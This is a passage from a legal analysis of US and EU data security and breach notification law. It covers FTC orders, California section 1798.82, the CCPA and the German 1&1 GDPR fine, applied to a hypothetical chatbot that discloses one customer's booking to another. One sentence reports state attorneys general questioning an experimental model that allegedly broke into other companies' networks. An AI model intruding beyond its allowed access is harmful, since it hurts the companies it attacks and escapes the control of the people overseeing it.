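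The FTC can therefore still accuse a company of unreasonable security, but it needs to be more precise when it orders a remedy. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, also said that an unfair practice must both cause substantial injury and violate a well-established standard in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. The court thought the FTC was relying on negligence, which applies only to interests that the law protects against accidental harm. For variant A, the FTC might have to show that a customer's interest in keeping an address private is one of those interests. The Third Circuit had rejected some of the extra requirements that Wyndham proposed and found that the FTC's allegations met the rest.

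### More specific orders from 2019

LabMD's order came from a contested case, not a settlement. But the law firm Debevoise pointed out in *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained similar requirements, so after the ruling companies might question whether those were enforceable too.

From 2019 the FTC's orders specified more safeguards, often in response to what had gone wrong in the case. Zoom had to limit repeated log-in attempts, and D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, had to provide automatic updates. The Atlantic Council examined 14 orders issued after the LabMD ruling. Twelve required penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Eight required controls on access to data, seven required the company to log and monitor access to sensitive information, and six required multifactor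 authentication, which means proof of identity in addition to a password.

The FTC also gained the power to approve or reject a company's outside assessor every two years, according to *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), a post by Andrew Smith, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau. Assessors had to keep their working documents and hand them over if the FTC asked. Companies had to present their written security programme to the board every year, and a senior officer had to certify compliance.

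The new orders still included the old general duty to identify foreseeable risks and design safeguards against them. Douglas Meal, one of Wyndham's former lawyers, and three colleagues criticized the orders in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (2020). The general duty seems open to the objection that succeeded in LabMD, but it's also the part of an order most likely to apply to a chatbot. If a company signed an order in 2019 and added an assistant in 2025, the order won't name safeguards against retrieval errors. The FTC would have to argue that such errors were a foreseeable risk the company should have assessed, which is the kind of dispute between experts that the LabMD court said a judge couldn't resolve.

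### Common law or contracts

In a 2014 article, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog called the FTC's settlements a "new common law of privacy". Common law is the law judges build up through decisions in individual cases. Judges don't decide FTC settlements, but on this view the settlements serve much the same function, because the FTC publishes them and lawyers read them to advise other clients. The Atlantic Council, which adopts the term, found that companies not under an FTC order have used the settlements to guide their own security. It also found that the security programmes they required barely changed for most of two decades, even though the companies and their failures varied widely.

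Critics reply that a settlement is more like a contract. The company signs it to end the case, admits nothing, and may accept terms that a court would never have imposed. In 2007, for example, the FTC settled with Guidance Software, which sold software and services for investigating computer breaches, after hackers exploited a weakness in the company's own website. The settlement required Guidance to supervise its service providers' security, although that had played no part in the complaint. The FTC put the same term in later orders. People who see settlements as common law think this is how a general standard develops, while critics think it shows that a settlement's terms may reveal little about what the law requires.

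The other objection is that companies don't get fair notice of what the standard requires. An FTC complaint usually lists several failures and alleges that they were unreasonable "taken together", so a reader can't tell whether any one of them would have been unreasonable on its own. Becker (2020), in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, calls the unfairness standard vague and says that all but one of the data breach cases had ended in settlement.

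The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that the settlements were "of little use" for working out what the law required, since they contain no admission of liability and mostly set out what the company must do in future. But it thought the complaints were useful, because the commissioners vote on each one and so reveal which practices they consider unfair. The court compared the complaint against Wyndham with a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a card payment processor, and found that they matched on five points, including readable card data and weak passwords.

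That comparison is good evidence that a careful lawyer could have predicted the FTC's case against Wyndham. The court was less sure that companies in 2008 knew to consult the FTC's complaints. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to use them for guidance, the agency couldn't give an example.

### What 47 cases have in common

A deployer that does consult the complaints can start with the Atlantic Council review. Its researchers began with 306 consumer protection cases that the FTC's online library tags "privacy and security". They kept 47. Besides cases that relied on another statute, they left out physical theft, careless disposal and misuse by insiders. To find out what the FTC considers unreasonable, they set aside three cases about specific false claims, such as a claim to offer end-to-end encryption. All of the remaining 44 complaints use the word "reasonable".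 These were the more common allegations:

| Alleged failure | Complaints (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Storing personal data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving well-known vulnerabilities open | 17 |
| Poor monitoring or control of network access | 14 |
| Inadequate staff training | 12 |
| Too little testing or auditing | 11 |
| Weak passwords or other credentials | 10 |
| Keeping data longer than necessary | 10 |
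| Giving people access to data they didn't need | 8 |
| Poor oversight of service providers | 8 |

The counts show what the FTC has chosen to allege in the few cases it resolves each year, not which failures do the most damage. They're also a poor guide to priorities for a chatbot. Encryption at rest, the subject of the most common allegation, wouldn't have prevented the rental company's disclosure, because the system decrypts a record before giving it to the assistant. Testing, access limits and deletion would do more. Oversight of service providers also matters if the company rents its model. In its complaint against the rewards company Upromise, the FTC faulted the company for not testing software before giving it to consumers and for not monitoring afterwards whether the software collected only what the company's policies allowed.

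The review also shows how the FTC argues that a company should have known its security was inadequate. The FTC cites warnings from security experts, common knowledge in the industry, publicly reported incidents and its own earlier complaints. It said in its case against the data company Reed Elsevier that experts had warned about weak passwords since the late 1990s. In the Drizly case, it pointed to incidents since 2013 in which companies had left passwords and access keys in online code repositories.

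The FTC usually says that a fix was cheap or free. It told TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, that free software to protect stored log-in details had been available since 2008. If a danger is well known and the fix is free, the exact probability of harm hardly matters, so the FTC can satisfy a cost-benefit test without estimating anything. The same argument would work against a rental company that hadn't added a simple identity check to its lookup tool. It wouldn't help with the $150,000 control, where the answer depends on the numbers.

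The standard can also change. In its 2013 complaint against LabMD, the FTC faulted the laboratory for not requiring measures such as periodic password changes. In 2016 the agency urged organisations in a post to rethink mandatory password changes, because research suggested that they didn't improve security. The Atlantic Council found no later complaint in which the agency faulted a company for not requiring them. What counts as reasonable for chatbots will probably change in a similar way, since the research on them is much newer.

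### The cases of 2025 and 2026

The FTC has continued to bring traditional cases. In 2025 it settled with GoDaddy over the security of its web-hosting service. That December it announced settlements with Illuminate, an education company, and Illusory Systems, which ran Nomad, a platform for transferring digital assets. Hackers stole about $186 million from Nomad's users in 2022, according to Tilley in *FTC Settlement Requires Tech Company to Return Millions Stolen by Hackers*. The FTC's proposed order required Nomad to fix the problems listed in the complaint, submit to an outside assessment every two years, and return any recovered money it hadn't already given back.

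The failures alleged in the Illuminate case resemble those in Wyndham. The FTC alleged that Illuminate stored students' data in readable text, controlled access poorly, and fell short on threat detection, software updates and monitoring (Federal Register, 2025). It also alleged that Illuminate had no comprehensive plan for responding to incidents until November 2022, months after the breach, and no policy for deleting old data until March 2022. The FTC said that "readily available and relatively low-cost" measures could have fixed each failure. It was also easy to argue that the breach was foreseeable because, according to the FTC, a vendor had warned Illuminate about numerous vulnerabilities almost two years before the hackers got in.

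The FTC approved the final order on June 5, 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). It lasts ten years, while the FTC's longstanding norm is 20, according to Inside Privacy. In other respects, the order became stricter after public comment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had asked for tighter limits on what Illuminate could keep, and its *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) says the final version adopted many of the group's recommendations. Illuminate may collect and keep only the data it reasonably needs to provide its services. It must also publish a schedule that gives the business need for keeping each kind of data and a deadline for deleting it.

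A limit like that would help with a chatbot even though the FTC wrote it with hackers in mind, because an assistant can't retrieve a record the company has deleted. If the rental company erased licence numbers once it no longer needed them, some variant B disclosures would become variant A.

Illuminate allegedly broke a promise to give prompt notice of "a breach or unintended disclosure" of school districts' data. Those words would cover a chatbot that showed one customer's record to another. A rental company that made the same promise to its customers could violate Section 5 by staying silent about either variant, even if no state law required it to notify anyone.

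## California's breach notification law and the statutes that followed it

Most notification duties in the United States come from state statutes, not from Section 5 or a company's own promises. California passed the first in 2002, and many states later copied its framework. California's law is now section 1798.82 of its Civil Code.

### From one state to fifty

In early 2005 California was the only state with a breach notification law, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). ChoicePoint, the data broker that sold records to impostors, agreed to notify victims in other states only after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy protection office, said that without the law, "they wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody."

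By April 2005, 26 states were considering notification bills. In *Data Security*, a report for Congress, Stevens (2006) counted 22 states with data security laws by December 2005. According to a law review article (Hamilton, 2025), 32 states passed notification laws in 2005 and 2006, 43 had one by 2008, and all 50 had one by 2018. In Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015), Pam Greenberg of the National Conference of State Legislatures credited the ChoicePoint breach with spurring a number of the laws. It wasn't the only cause, since other companies also disclosed breaches in 2005.

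### The elements of section 1798.82

GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the section as California last amended it. A business that owns or licenses "computerized data" must notify a California resident if an unauthorised person has acquired the resident's unencrypted personal information from it, or if the business reasonably believes this has happened.

The rental company's booking database is plainly computerised data. Whether a trained model's parameters also count is a separate question, which matters for memorised data. Paper files don't count in California or most other places. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, found that only nine clearly extend notification to paper records.

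A business that holds data for someone else must tell the owner about a breach immediately, and the owner notifies the people concerned. If the rental company hires a vendor to run its assistant and the vendor is the first to discover that a reply disclosed a customer's data, the vendor tells the rental company, which writes to the customer.

"Personal information" has a much narrower meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. It means a person's name together with at least one of these items:

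- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence, passport, tax, military or other government identity number
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to open the account
- medical or health insurance information
- biometric data used to authenticate someone, such as a fingerprint
- data from an automated licence plate reader
- genetic data

A username or email address also counts if it is exposed with the password or security answer that opens the account. According to Stevens, California's list in 2006 had only Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers and financial accounts. The legislature has since added the other items, but a court can't add one, even if its exposure turned out to be dangerous.

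The statute excludes information lawfully made available to the general public from federal, state or local government records. The exclusion doesn't cover everything on the internet. If someone posts a stranger's passport number on a forum and a model later repeats it, the number doesn't become a public record just because a search engine could have found it.

A breach is an "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. An employee or agent who acquires the information in good faith, for the company's purposes, doesn't cause a breach unless someone then uses the information or discloses it further without authorisation. This exception covers a rental clerk who opens the wrong booking, notices the mistake and closes it.

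Since January 1, 2026, a business has had 30 calendar days to notify people after it discovers or learns of a breach. It can take longer if it needs to accommodate law enforcement, or to determine the scope of the breach and restore its system. Before then, the law required notice in "the most expedient time possible". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only about 10% of the California notifications from 2020 to 2025 that it could date would have met a 30-day limit.

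The notification period doesn't start until the company knows something has happened, which is a weakness when only the customer who received the wrong record knows about it. Public records won't show much about such incidents either. A company must send a sample notice to the California Attorney General, who publishes it in a searchable list, only if a single breach requires the company to notify more than 500 Californians. Disclosures that an assistant makes one record at a time may never appear in that list, unless the company treats every wrong reply from the same faulty lookup as one breach.

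### Variant A: a name, an address and some dates

The company owes no notice in variant A under California's law, as under a typical statute, because nothing in the record is on the state's list. Lawmakers wrote such lists mainly with identity theft in mind.

A real booking record may contain more than the one in the example, such as a note that the customer needs hand controls because of a spinal injury. California defines medical information to include information about someone's physical condition, so the note is probably listed data. If cameras at the rental lot's gate read number plates, the time the customer drove out may be listed too. A company could therefore owe notice for one reply but not another, even though the same fault in the lookup tool caused both. To know which replies require notice, it needs a record of what the assistant told people.

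The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Proposed Model Data Breach Notification Law* (2024), by a group of privacy lawyers, technologists and regulators, criticises fixed lists because criminals now want many kinds of data that the lists omit, and legislators must amend a statute each time they recognise a new danger. The group proposes a broad definition covering any information about an identifiable person, including a home address. For the most sensitive items, such as licence numbers, a company would have to notify people unless it determined that harm was unlikely. For other information, it would have to notify them if harm was likely. Harm would include physical injury and psychological distress as well as financial loss.

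Under that proposal, variant A would usually require no notice, but the company would still have to consider whether this customer was in danger. The argument against requiring notice more often is that people ignore warnings when they receive too many. The Sedona Conference itself opposes notice for every incident, partly because consumers who get many vague letters stop taking steps such as freezing their credit.

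### Variant B: who counts as unauthorised?

In variant B, the assistant's reply includes the other customer's name and driver's licence number. The data is computerised, of a type the statute lists, and unencrypted by the time the assistant sends it. The remaining dispute is whether a customer who asked an honest question made an "unauthorized acquisition".

The company can argue that nobody breached its security, because it authorised the assistant to read bookings and answer questions about them, and the customer used the service as intended. Acquisition is also something a recipient does, whereas here the mistake was entirely the company's. Section 1798.82 covers only acquisition, and California has used broader language when it wanted to cover such mistakes. A separate statute, summarised in IAPP's *US State Breach Notification Chart*, requires licensed clinics and other health facilities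 to report any unauthorised "access to, or use or disclosure of" a patient's medical information.

The other customer would point out that the duty to notify arises when "an unauthorized person" acquires the information. That phrase concerns who received the data, not how they got it. The customer who asked was entitled to see only their own booking but was shown someone else's.

The exception for employees also supports requiring notice. If an innocent acquisition could never be a breach, the legislature wouldn't have needed to exempt employees and agents who act in good faith, and it exempted only them, not customers. The exception also ends if the information is subject to "further unauthorized disclosure", so a breach can begin with someone inside the company who was allowed to see the record. The assistant is in much the same position as that employee, because it fetched the record for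 the company's purposes and then gave it to someone else.

ChoicePoint's conduct is further evidence. The company sent Californians a letter under this law although nobody had broken in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, the letter said that the company had inadvertently given a criminal gang access to their information. This evidence is weaker because ChoicePoint's buyers had lied about who they were, and no court decided whether the statute required the letters.

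California's wording better supports the argument for notice. Notice also fits the law's purpose, because customers need to know that their licence number got out, regardless of whether a thief took it or a chatbot sent it. The company has a financial reason to notify too. A letter to one person is cheap, even with the 12 months of free identity theft services that California requires from a company that was the source of a breach exposing a licence number. Failing to notify can cost up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse.

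No court or attorney general appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's reply can be a notifiable breach. Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) tracks 307 enforcement activities by state attorneys general through April 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states demanded answers about an experimental model that allegedly broke into other companies' networks in July 2026. That dispute concerns an intrusion, so it won't settle whether a model's reply to a customer can be a notifiable breach.

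### Acquisition, access or both

Other states define a breach differently. The Sedona Conference found that the vast majority require acquisition, as California does, while a minority use access, which is broader. These are some examples:

| What triggers the duty | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised acquisition | California, Colorado, Minnesota, Utah |
| Unauthorised access | Florida, New Jersey |
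| Either one | Connecticut, New York, Rhode Island |
| Both together | Arizona |

The difference between access and acquisition matters most when a hacker has been inside a system but may not have copied anything. In a state that requires notification only after acquisition, a company with poor logs can say that it has no evidence anyone took the data. The Sedona Conference prefers an access standard partly because it doesn't want to reward companies for keeping fewer logs. New York used to require acquisition but now requires notification after either access or acquisition.

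Whether a statute refers to data being "accessed" or "acquired" matters less for a chatbot's reply, because the text appears on the customer's screen and may stay in the chat history, so the customer has done both. In every state, it is unclear whether this was unauthorised. Puerto Rico's law comes closest to an answer, because it covers any situation in which "access has been permitted to unauthorized persons". A company whose own system let the wrong person see a record would have trouble arguing that its permission made the access lawful.

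Whether a statute is triggered by access or by acquisition matters more for stored conversations. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding three Sears Home Services databases open to anyone on the internet. They held about 3.7 million records, including chat transcripts and audio recordings, with customers' names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Opening such a file could be enough for a breach in a state that uses access, while a state that uses acquisition might require evidence that someone took a copy. But none of these details is on California's list, so if a transcript contained nothing more sensitive, its exposure would fall outside California's statute for the same reason as variant A.

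A driver's licence number is much more widely covered. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 24 of the 51 jurisdictions include all government identity documents and another 25 include some, typically driver's licences. Only 24 cover medical information, and 22 cover biometric data. A hospital visit that a customer mentions to an assistant could therefore be covered in one state but not in another.

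### Exceptions when harm is unlikely

California requires notice however small the risk of harm. The vast majority of states make notice depend on some assessment of harm, according to the Sedona Conference, but IAPP's chart shows that they define the harm differently. Alabama requires notice only if the breach is reasonably likely to cause "substantial harm". Colorado excuses a company from giving notice if it investigates promptly and finds that misuse hasn't occurred and isn't reasonably likely. Arizona excuses a company if the breach isn't reasonably likely to cause "substantial economic loss".

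So the rental company could owe notice to a Californian but not to an Arizonan whose licence number appeared in an identical reply. The Arizonan is unlikely to suffer a substantial financial loss, because the number went to one identifiable customer who wasn't looking for it and may have reported the mistake. But Arizona's test would also excuse the company from giving notice if that customer turned out to be someone the Arizonan was hiding from, because that danger isn't economic.

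To judge the risk more consistently, the Sedona Conference recommends four factors from federal health privacy law: the sensitivity of the information, who received it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and what the company has done to reduce the danger. In variant B, the customer's innocence and a promise to delete the licence number would count in the company's favour, but the number's sensitivity and the fact that the customer has already read it would count against the company. The Sedona Conference would let a company rely on an employee's or vendor's assurance that they destroyed the data, but says that other people's assurances may not be enough.

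A larger problem is that the company usually decides for itself whether anyone will be harmed, and it has a financial reason to conclude that nobody will be. To limit that temptation, Alaska and Vermont require a company to inform the attorney general if it uses the exception, and Florida requires it to consult law enforcement. These requirements could be the only way a regulator learns of a single disclosure by a chatbot, since many states, including California, require a report to the attorney general only when a breach affects hundreds of people or more.

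### Federal rules that reach disclosure

Some federal rules cover a company's own mistakes more clearly than the typical state statute does. These rules apply only to particular industries, and a state may defer to them. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 42 jurisdictions that fully or partly exempt financial institutions that comply with federal law, and 33 that do the same for organisations under the federal health privacy law.

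That health law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its notification rule applies to the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of health information in a way that HIPAA doesn't permit. The rule presumes that such an event is a breach, and the organisation can avoid giving notice only by using the four factors to show a low probability that the information has been compromised. If a hospital's AI assistant gave one patient's test results to another, the hospital would be presumed to have to notify the patient, and it couldn't rebut that presumption by arguing that a disclosure isn't an acquisition.

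Many health apps fall outside HIPAA, but the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers those that keep personal health records. It defines a breach as the acquisition of identifiable health information without the individual's authorisation. In 2023 the FTC enforced the rule for the first time, against GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on prescription drugs. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and other companies for advertising, without users' authorisation, and had never notified them. GoodRx settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested whether a company's deliberate sharing of data, with no hacker involved, was a breach. In 2024 the FTC amended the rule to say expressly that a breach includes an unauthorised disclosure.

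GoodRx is useful for variant B because the rule requires the patient to authorise the disclosure. A company can't authorise a disclosure merely by building a system that makes it. Section 1798.82 doesn't specify whose authorisation counts, so the rental company could argue that its own is enough.

The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers financial firms other than banks, also depends on the customer's authorisation. It protects nearly all non-public information that a firm holds about its customers, not just a short list, and it presumes that unauthorised access led to acquisition unless the firm has reliable evidence that it didn't. A lender's chatbot could therefore trigger the rule even by disclosing a customer's repayment history. The firm must report to the FTC, not to the customer, and only for larger incidents, such as a lookup fault that affected many borrowers rather than one wrong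 reply. Banks follow separate guidance. According to Stevens, the version issued in 2005 called for telling customers if misuse of their information had occurred or was "reasonably possible". A company that rents cars by the day normally isn't a financial firm under the rule, though a dealer that leases them for long periods can be.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, dealt with accidents most directly. Its old rule defined a breach as someone intentionally gaining access to customer information, or using or disclosing it, without authorisation. In 2023 the FCC removed the requirement of intent, so the definition also covered inadvertent disclosures. The new rule has an exception for employees who act in good faith, and carriers don't have to tell customers if they reasonably determine that harm is unlikely. Industry groups sued, arguing that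 the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rule, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld it in 2025. The case was not about whether an accident can be a breach.

The FCC had to change its rule to include accidents because the old rule required intent, a word that California's statute has never contained. The change therefore doesn't prove, as the rental company might argue, that lawmakers say so when they want to include accidents.

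### Suing under section 1798.150

A customer who never received a required notice often has little legal recourse. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 24 of the 51 jurisdictions let individuals sue over notification failures, often with tight limits. In California, the customer must have lost money or property to sue and can't recover damages from a business. The customer in variant B may have a better claim over the disclosure itself.

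The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) requires a business to use reasonable security "appropriate to the nature of the personal information" it collects, in the text reproduced by Greenberg Traurig. Section 1798.150, as quoted in Skadden's *District Court Rulings Could Signal Expansion of California Consumer Privacy Right* (2025), lets consumers sue if their information is "subject to an unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" because the business violated this duty. Successful plaintiffs can recover a sum set by statute without proving a financial loss, which makes the section attractive for class actions.

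A company is liable under the section only if someone's data is disclosed and the company's precautions were unreasonable. Notification law and the FTC's cases treat these two questions separately. A careless lookup tool therefore doesn't make a company liable under the section until it exposes someone's data. For variant B, the customer would need to show that omitting the identity check was unreasonable. The simulation by Zhao and colleagues, in which such a check stopped the leaks, would be helpful evidence.

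The section's grammar has also caused a dispute. On one reading, liability always requires unauthorised access followed by exfiltration, theft or disclosure, which fits a hacking case. On another, disclosure alone is enough, so a business can be liable for releasing data even if nobody broke in to get it.

Several federal trial judges have allowed claims to proceed when the plaintiffs didn't allege a hack. Baker Donelson's *Recent CCPA Decision Portends Potential Expansion of Class Action Liability Exposure* describes three such cases. In *Stasi v. Inmediata* (2020), the plaintiffs alleged that a health company had left their information accessible on the internet, but not that anyone had stolen it. In *Ramos v. Wells Fargo* (2023), a customer alleged that unknown people had seen information about a savings account because the bank hadn't protected it properly, but didn't allege a data breach.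 In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that the bank had disclosed their information to other companies through tracking tools on its website.

Two cases from 2024 also concerned sharing data with advertisers, this time by online mental health services. WilmerHale's *Year in Review* (2025) reports that the claim against one of them, BetterHelp, survived because the plaintiffs alleged a security failure as well as a disclosure. They said BetterHelp had disclosed their email addresses and given a recent college graduate responsibility for decisions about user data. The second allegation resembles the FTC's complaint against Lilly, which had left its email program to an employee with no relevant experience.

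All of these rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. None found that a company had violated the law, and other judges don't have to follow them. IAPP's *Beyond data breaches* treats *Shah* as a sign that courts are growing more open to claims beyond security incidents. Hogan Lovells' *The next battlefront* objects that lawyers had widely understood the section to cover only data breach litigation, and that such decisions threaten to extend it far beyond that. However, O'Melveny's litigation tracker lists a CCPA claim that a court dismissed in February 2021 because the plaintiff had no private right to sue.

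The objection is strongest against the advertising cases. A bank that deliberately installs a tracking tool may have failed to get its customers' consent, but it's less obvious that its security failed. *Stasi* doesn't have that difficulty, because nobody meant to put the data on the open internet. The rental company's mistake resembles the one in *Stasi*. The company never intended to show one customer another's licence number, and better access control would have prevented the disclosure. A judge could therefore reject *Shah* and still let variant B go ahead.

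A claim under section 1798.150 would probably fail in Variant A too, because the section covers only a short list of data, which includes driver's licence numbers but not home addresses. The CCPA's general duty of reasonable security isn't limited to that list. If the rental company is large enough for the Act to apply, California's attorney general or its privacy agency could act against it for leaving customers' addresses and rental dates accessible to other customers, even though the customers whose data was exposed couldn't sue under section 1798.150 and the company didn't have to notify them.

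## The 1&1 call centre case and the European rules on security and breaches

A customer's name and phone number aren't among the data listed in California's notification law. In Germany, the disclosure of one customer's phone number led a regulator to fine 1&1, a telecoms company, €9.55 million, which a court later cut to €900,000. The case is the closest human precedent for a language model disclosing personal data in conversation, because nobody broke into a system and a company representative gave out the number in answer to a caller's question.

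The regulator acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR protects all personal data, not just listed types, and lets regulators fine a company for a first offence, which the FTC usually can't do.

### The phone call

In 2018 a woman called 1&1's helpline to get her former partner's new mobile number. She posed as his wife, according to DZ CompliancePartner (2021), a compliance firm that writes for German cooperative banks. She had to give only his name and date of birth before the helpline employee told her the number. She used it to harass him by phone, according to R&W Online (2020), a German legal publication. He pressed criminal charges for stalking, which led to the proceedings against 1&1.

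The employee had followed the rules of 1&1, which accepted a name and date of birth even when the caller was openly not the contract holder. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the regulator for telecoms companies, therefore based its case on the procedure rather than the employee's conduct, and alleged gross negligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the regulator thought the procedure put the entire customer base at risk.

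### What counts as an adequate identity check

On November 11, 2020, the Bonn Regional Court ruled that 1&1 had violated Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk. Call centre staff don't usually know the customers who ring them, so the company needs a reliable way to tell who is calling. Other people can easily find out a customer's name and date of birth, and the court thought relying on these details exposed customers to a real risk of crime.

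Better checks would have taken little money or staff time. According to Clifford Chance's *German court slashes GDPR fine* (2021), the court suggested asking for contract details or a customer number, and said the company could have made the change in the two years before the GDPR applied. After the complaint, 1&1 began asking callers for more information, including a customer, contract or order number and the last four digits of the customer's bank account number. At the end of 2019 it switched to a five-digit service PIN.

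By this reasoning, the street check in Zhao and colleagues' simulation would be too weak on its own. It works when the rental company's assistant might confuse two customers with the same name, because an honest customer gives their own street. But it does little against callers who lie, since a former partner, for example, probably knows the customer's street too.

1&1 believed its procedure was lawful. The regulator had set no requirements for identity checks in call centres, and no one had criticised the procedure before. The court treated this as a reason to reduce the fine, not as a defence. In the United States, by contrast, the FTC's claim against Wyndham would have failed if the court had found that Wyndham lacked fair notice. A European deployer that argues there were no specific rules for chatbots can probably hope for a smaller fine at most.

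### Fault without a guilty employee

The court also had to decide whether a regulator could fine a company without identifying anyone who had done wrong. German law on regulatory offences normally requires wrongdoing by a manager or other senior representative, and the notice to 1&1 named no one. According to Wybitul and Venn, in *Verteidigung von Unternehmen gegen Geldbußen nach Art. 83 DS-GVO*, the Bonn court held that the GDPR penalises the violation itself, regardless of which individuals caused it. The court took EU competition law as its model. Three months later, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a case against the property company Deutsche Wohnen.

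The EU Court of Justice settled the dispute in December 2023, when it ruled on the Berlin case. It held that a regulator can fine a company without attributing the violation to an identified person, but only if the violation was intentional or negligent.

This makes a chatbot case much easier to bring, because employees may not have done anything wrong on the day an assistant discloses a record. Otherwise, a regulator would have to work out which engineer or manager should have noticed the faulty lookup, perhaps years after the company installed it. The company can still argue that it wasn't negligent.

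### Why the fine fell by 90%

German regulators calculated fines largely from turnover. 1&1's turnover was €3.63 billion in 2018, and the GDPR allowed a fine of up to 2% of that, or €72.6 million. The regulator kept the fine in the lower part of the range because the company cooperated.

The court accepted that turnover matters but said the facts of the violation come first. A formula based mainly on turnover produces too large a fine when a big company commits a minor violation, and too small a fine when a small company commits a serious one.

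The court considered 1&1's violation minor because, according to Data Protection Report's *German court cuts multimillion GDPR fine by 90%* (2020), it was a single case of misuse and the company hadn't acted intentionally. Callers who passed the check could get names, addresses, phone numbers and general contract information, but not call records or bank details. 1&1's cooperation, its clean record and the damage to its reputation also counted in its favour, as did its reason for the weak check, which was to make the helpline easy to use.

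A rental company couldn't rely on all of this. The court saw little danger of a mass leak because a call centre gives out one record per call, but a faulty lookup can repeat its mistake, and an attacker can write a program to question a chatbot repeatedly. Much also depends on whether a court counts every customer theoretically exposed or only those really at risk. DZ CompliancePartner puts the first group at 7.4 million in the 1&amp;1 case, although the second was small.

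The court's treatment of sensitivity is less convincing. It reasoned that names, addresses and phone numbers don't ordinarily put anyone at particular risk, though it accepted that they sometimes can, but these details did put the customer in this case at risk.

Both sides withdrew their appeals, so the judgment is final. The €900,000 fine was about 0.025% of 1&1's 2018 turnover, whereas Lilly paid the FTC nothing for its mistaken email.

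### Security and notification under the GDPR

Article 32 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures". A company decides what is appropriate by considering the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. This is close to the American cost-benefit test, but Article 32 has no rule that a company may omit any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent. It also calls for regular testing, and it binds both the company and any vendors that process data on its behalf.

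Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The rental company's argument about "acquisition" under Californian law would fail here because this definition includes disclosure.

Under Article 33, the company must keep an internal record of every breach. It must also notify the regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to tell them if, for example, encryption made the data unreadable or the company has since removed the high risk.

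### A disclosure doesn't prove that security was inadequate

The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a data breach isn't enough to prove that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate (Case C-340/21). The case followed a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that put millions of people's data on the internet. One of those people sued for compensation because they feared their data would be misused. The Court reasoned that the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk and doesn't expect them to eliminate it. But in a claim for compensation, the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate.

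Case C-687/21, decided in January 2024, is closer to the rental example. A customer in a German electronics shop was buying an appliance on credit. Another customer jumped the queue, and staff gave that person the appliance and the buyer's papers, which contained the buyer's address, employer, income and bank details. An employee got everything back within about half an hour. The Court held that the mistake alone didn't prove inadequate security, although it can be a sign of careless organisation. As in the Bulgarian case, the shop had to prove that its measures were appropriate.

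The burden of proof could decide a case about a chatbot. Suppose nobody knows how often the rental company's assistant mixes up customers, because the company never tested it on customers who share a name and kept no logs of its replies. In the United States, the FTC has to prove that the practice was unfair and might fail for lack of evidence. In a European compensation claim, the company would have to prove that its security was appropriate, and without that evidence it would lose. It therefore has a reason to run the tests and keep the logs before anything goes wrong.

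Both cases also deal with non-financial harm. In the Bulgarian case, the Court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation, if the person proves it. In the shop case, it said that a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough when the stranger demonstrably never learned what was in the papers. A rental company could seldom show that after a chatbot disclosure, since the other customer has normally read the reply. So the customer in variant A might have a claim in Europe, though not for the disclosure alone. In California, the same customer would probably have no claim under section 1798.150.

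### Is every wrong reply a breach of security?

The words "breach of security" in Article 4(12) leave room for a defence that the rental company could also try in California. It could argue that no safeguard failed, because the lookup tool returned the first match, as its programmers had written it to do.

A breach of security doesn't require a safeguard to fail. If it did, a company with no safeguards could never have a breach. Article 32 also lists unauthorised disclosure among the risks that security has to address. Keeping one customer's booking from another is therefore part of security, and a reply that discloses it is a breach even if every component ran as programmed. This reading fits the Court of Justice's rulings that a breach doesn't prove inadequate measures, which would make little sense if only inadequate measures could produce a breach.

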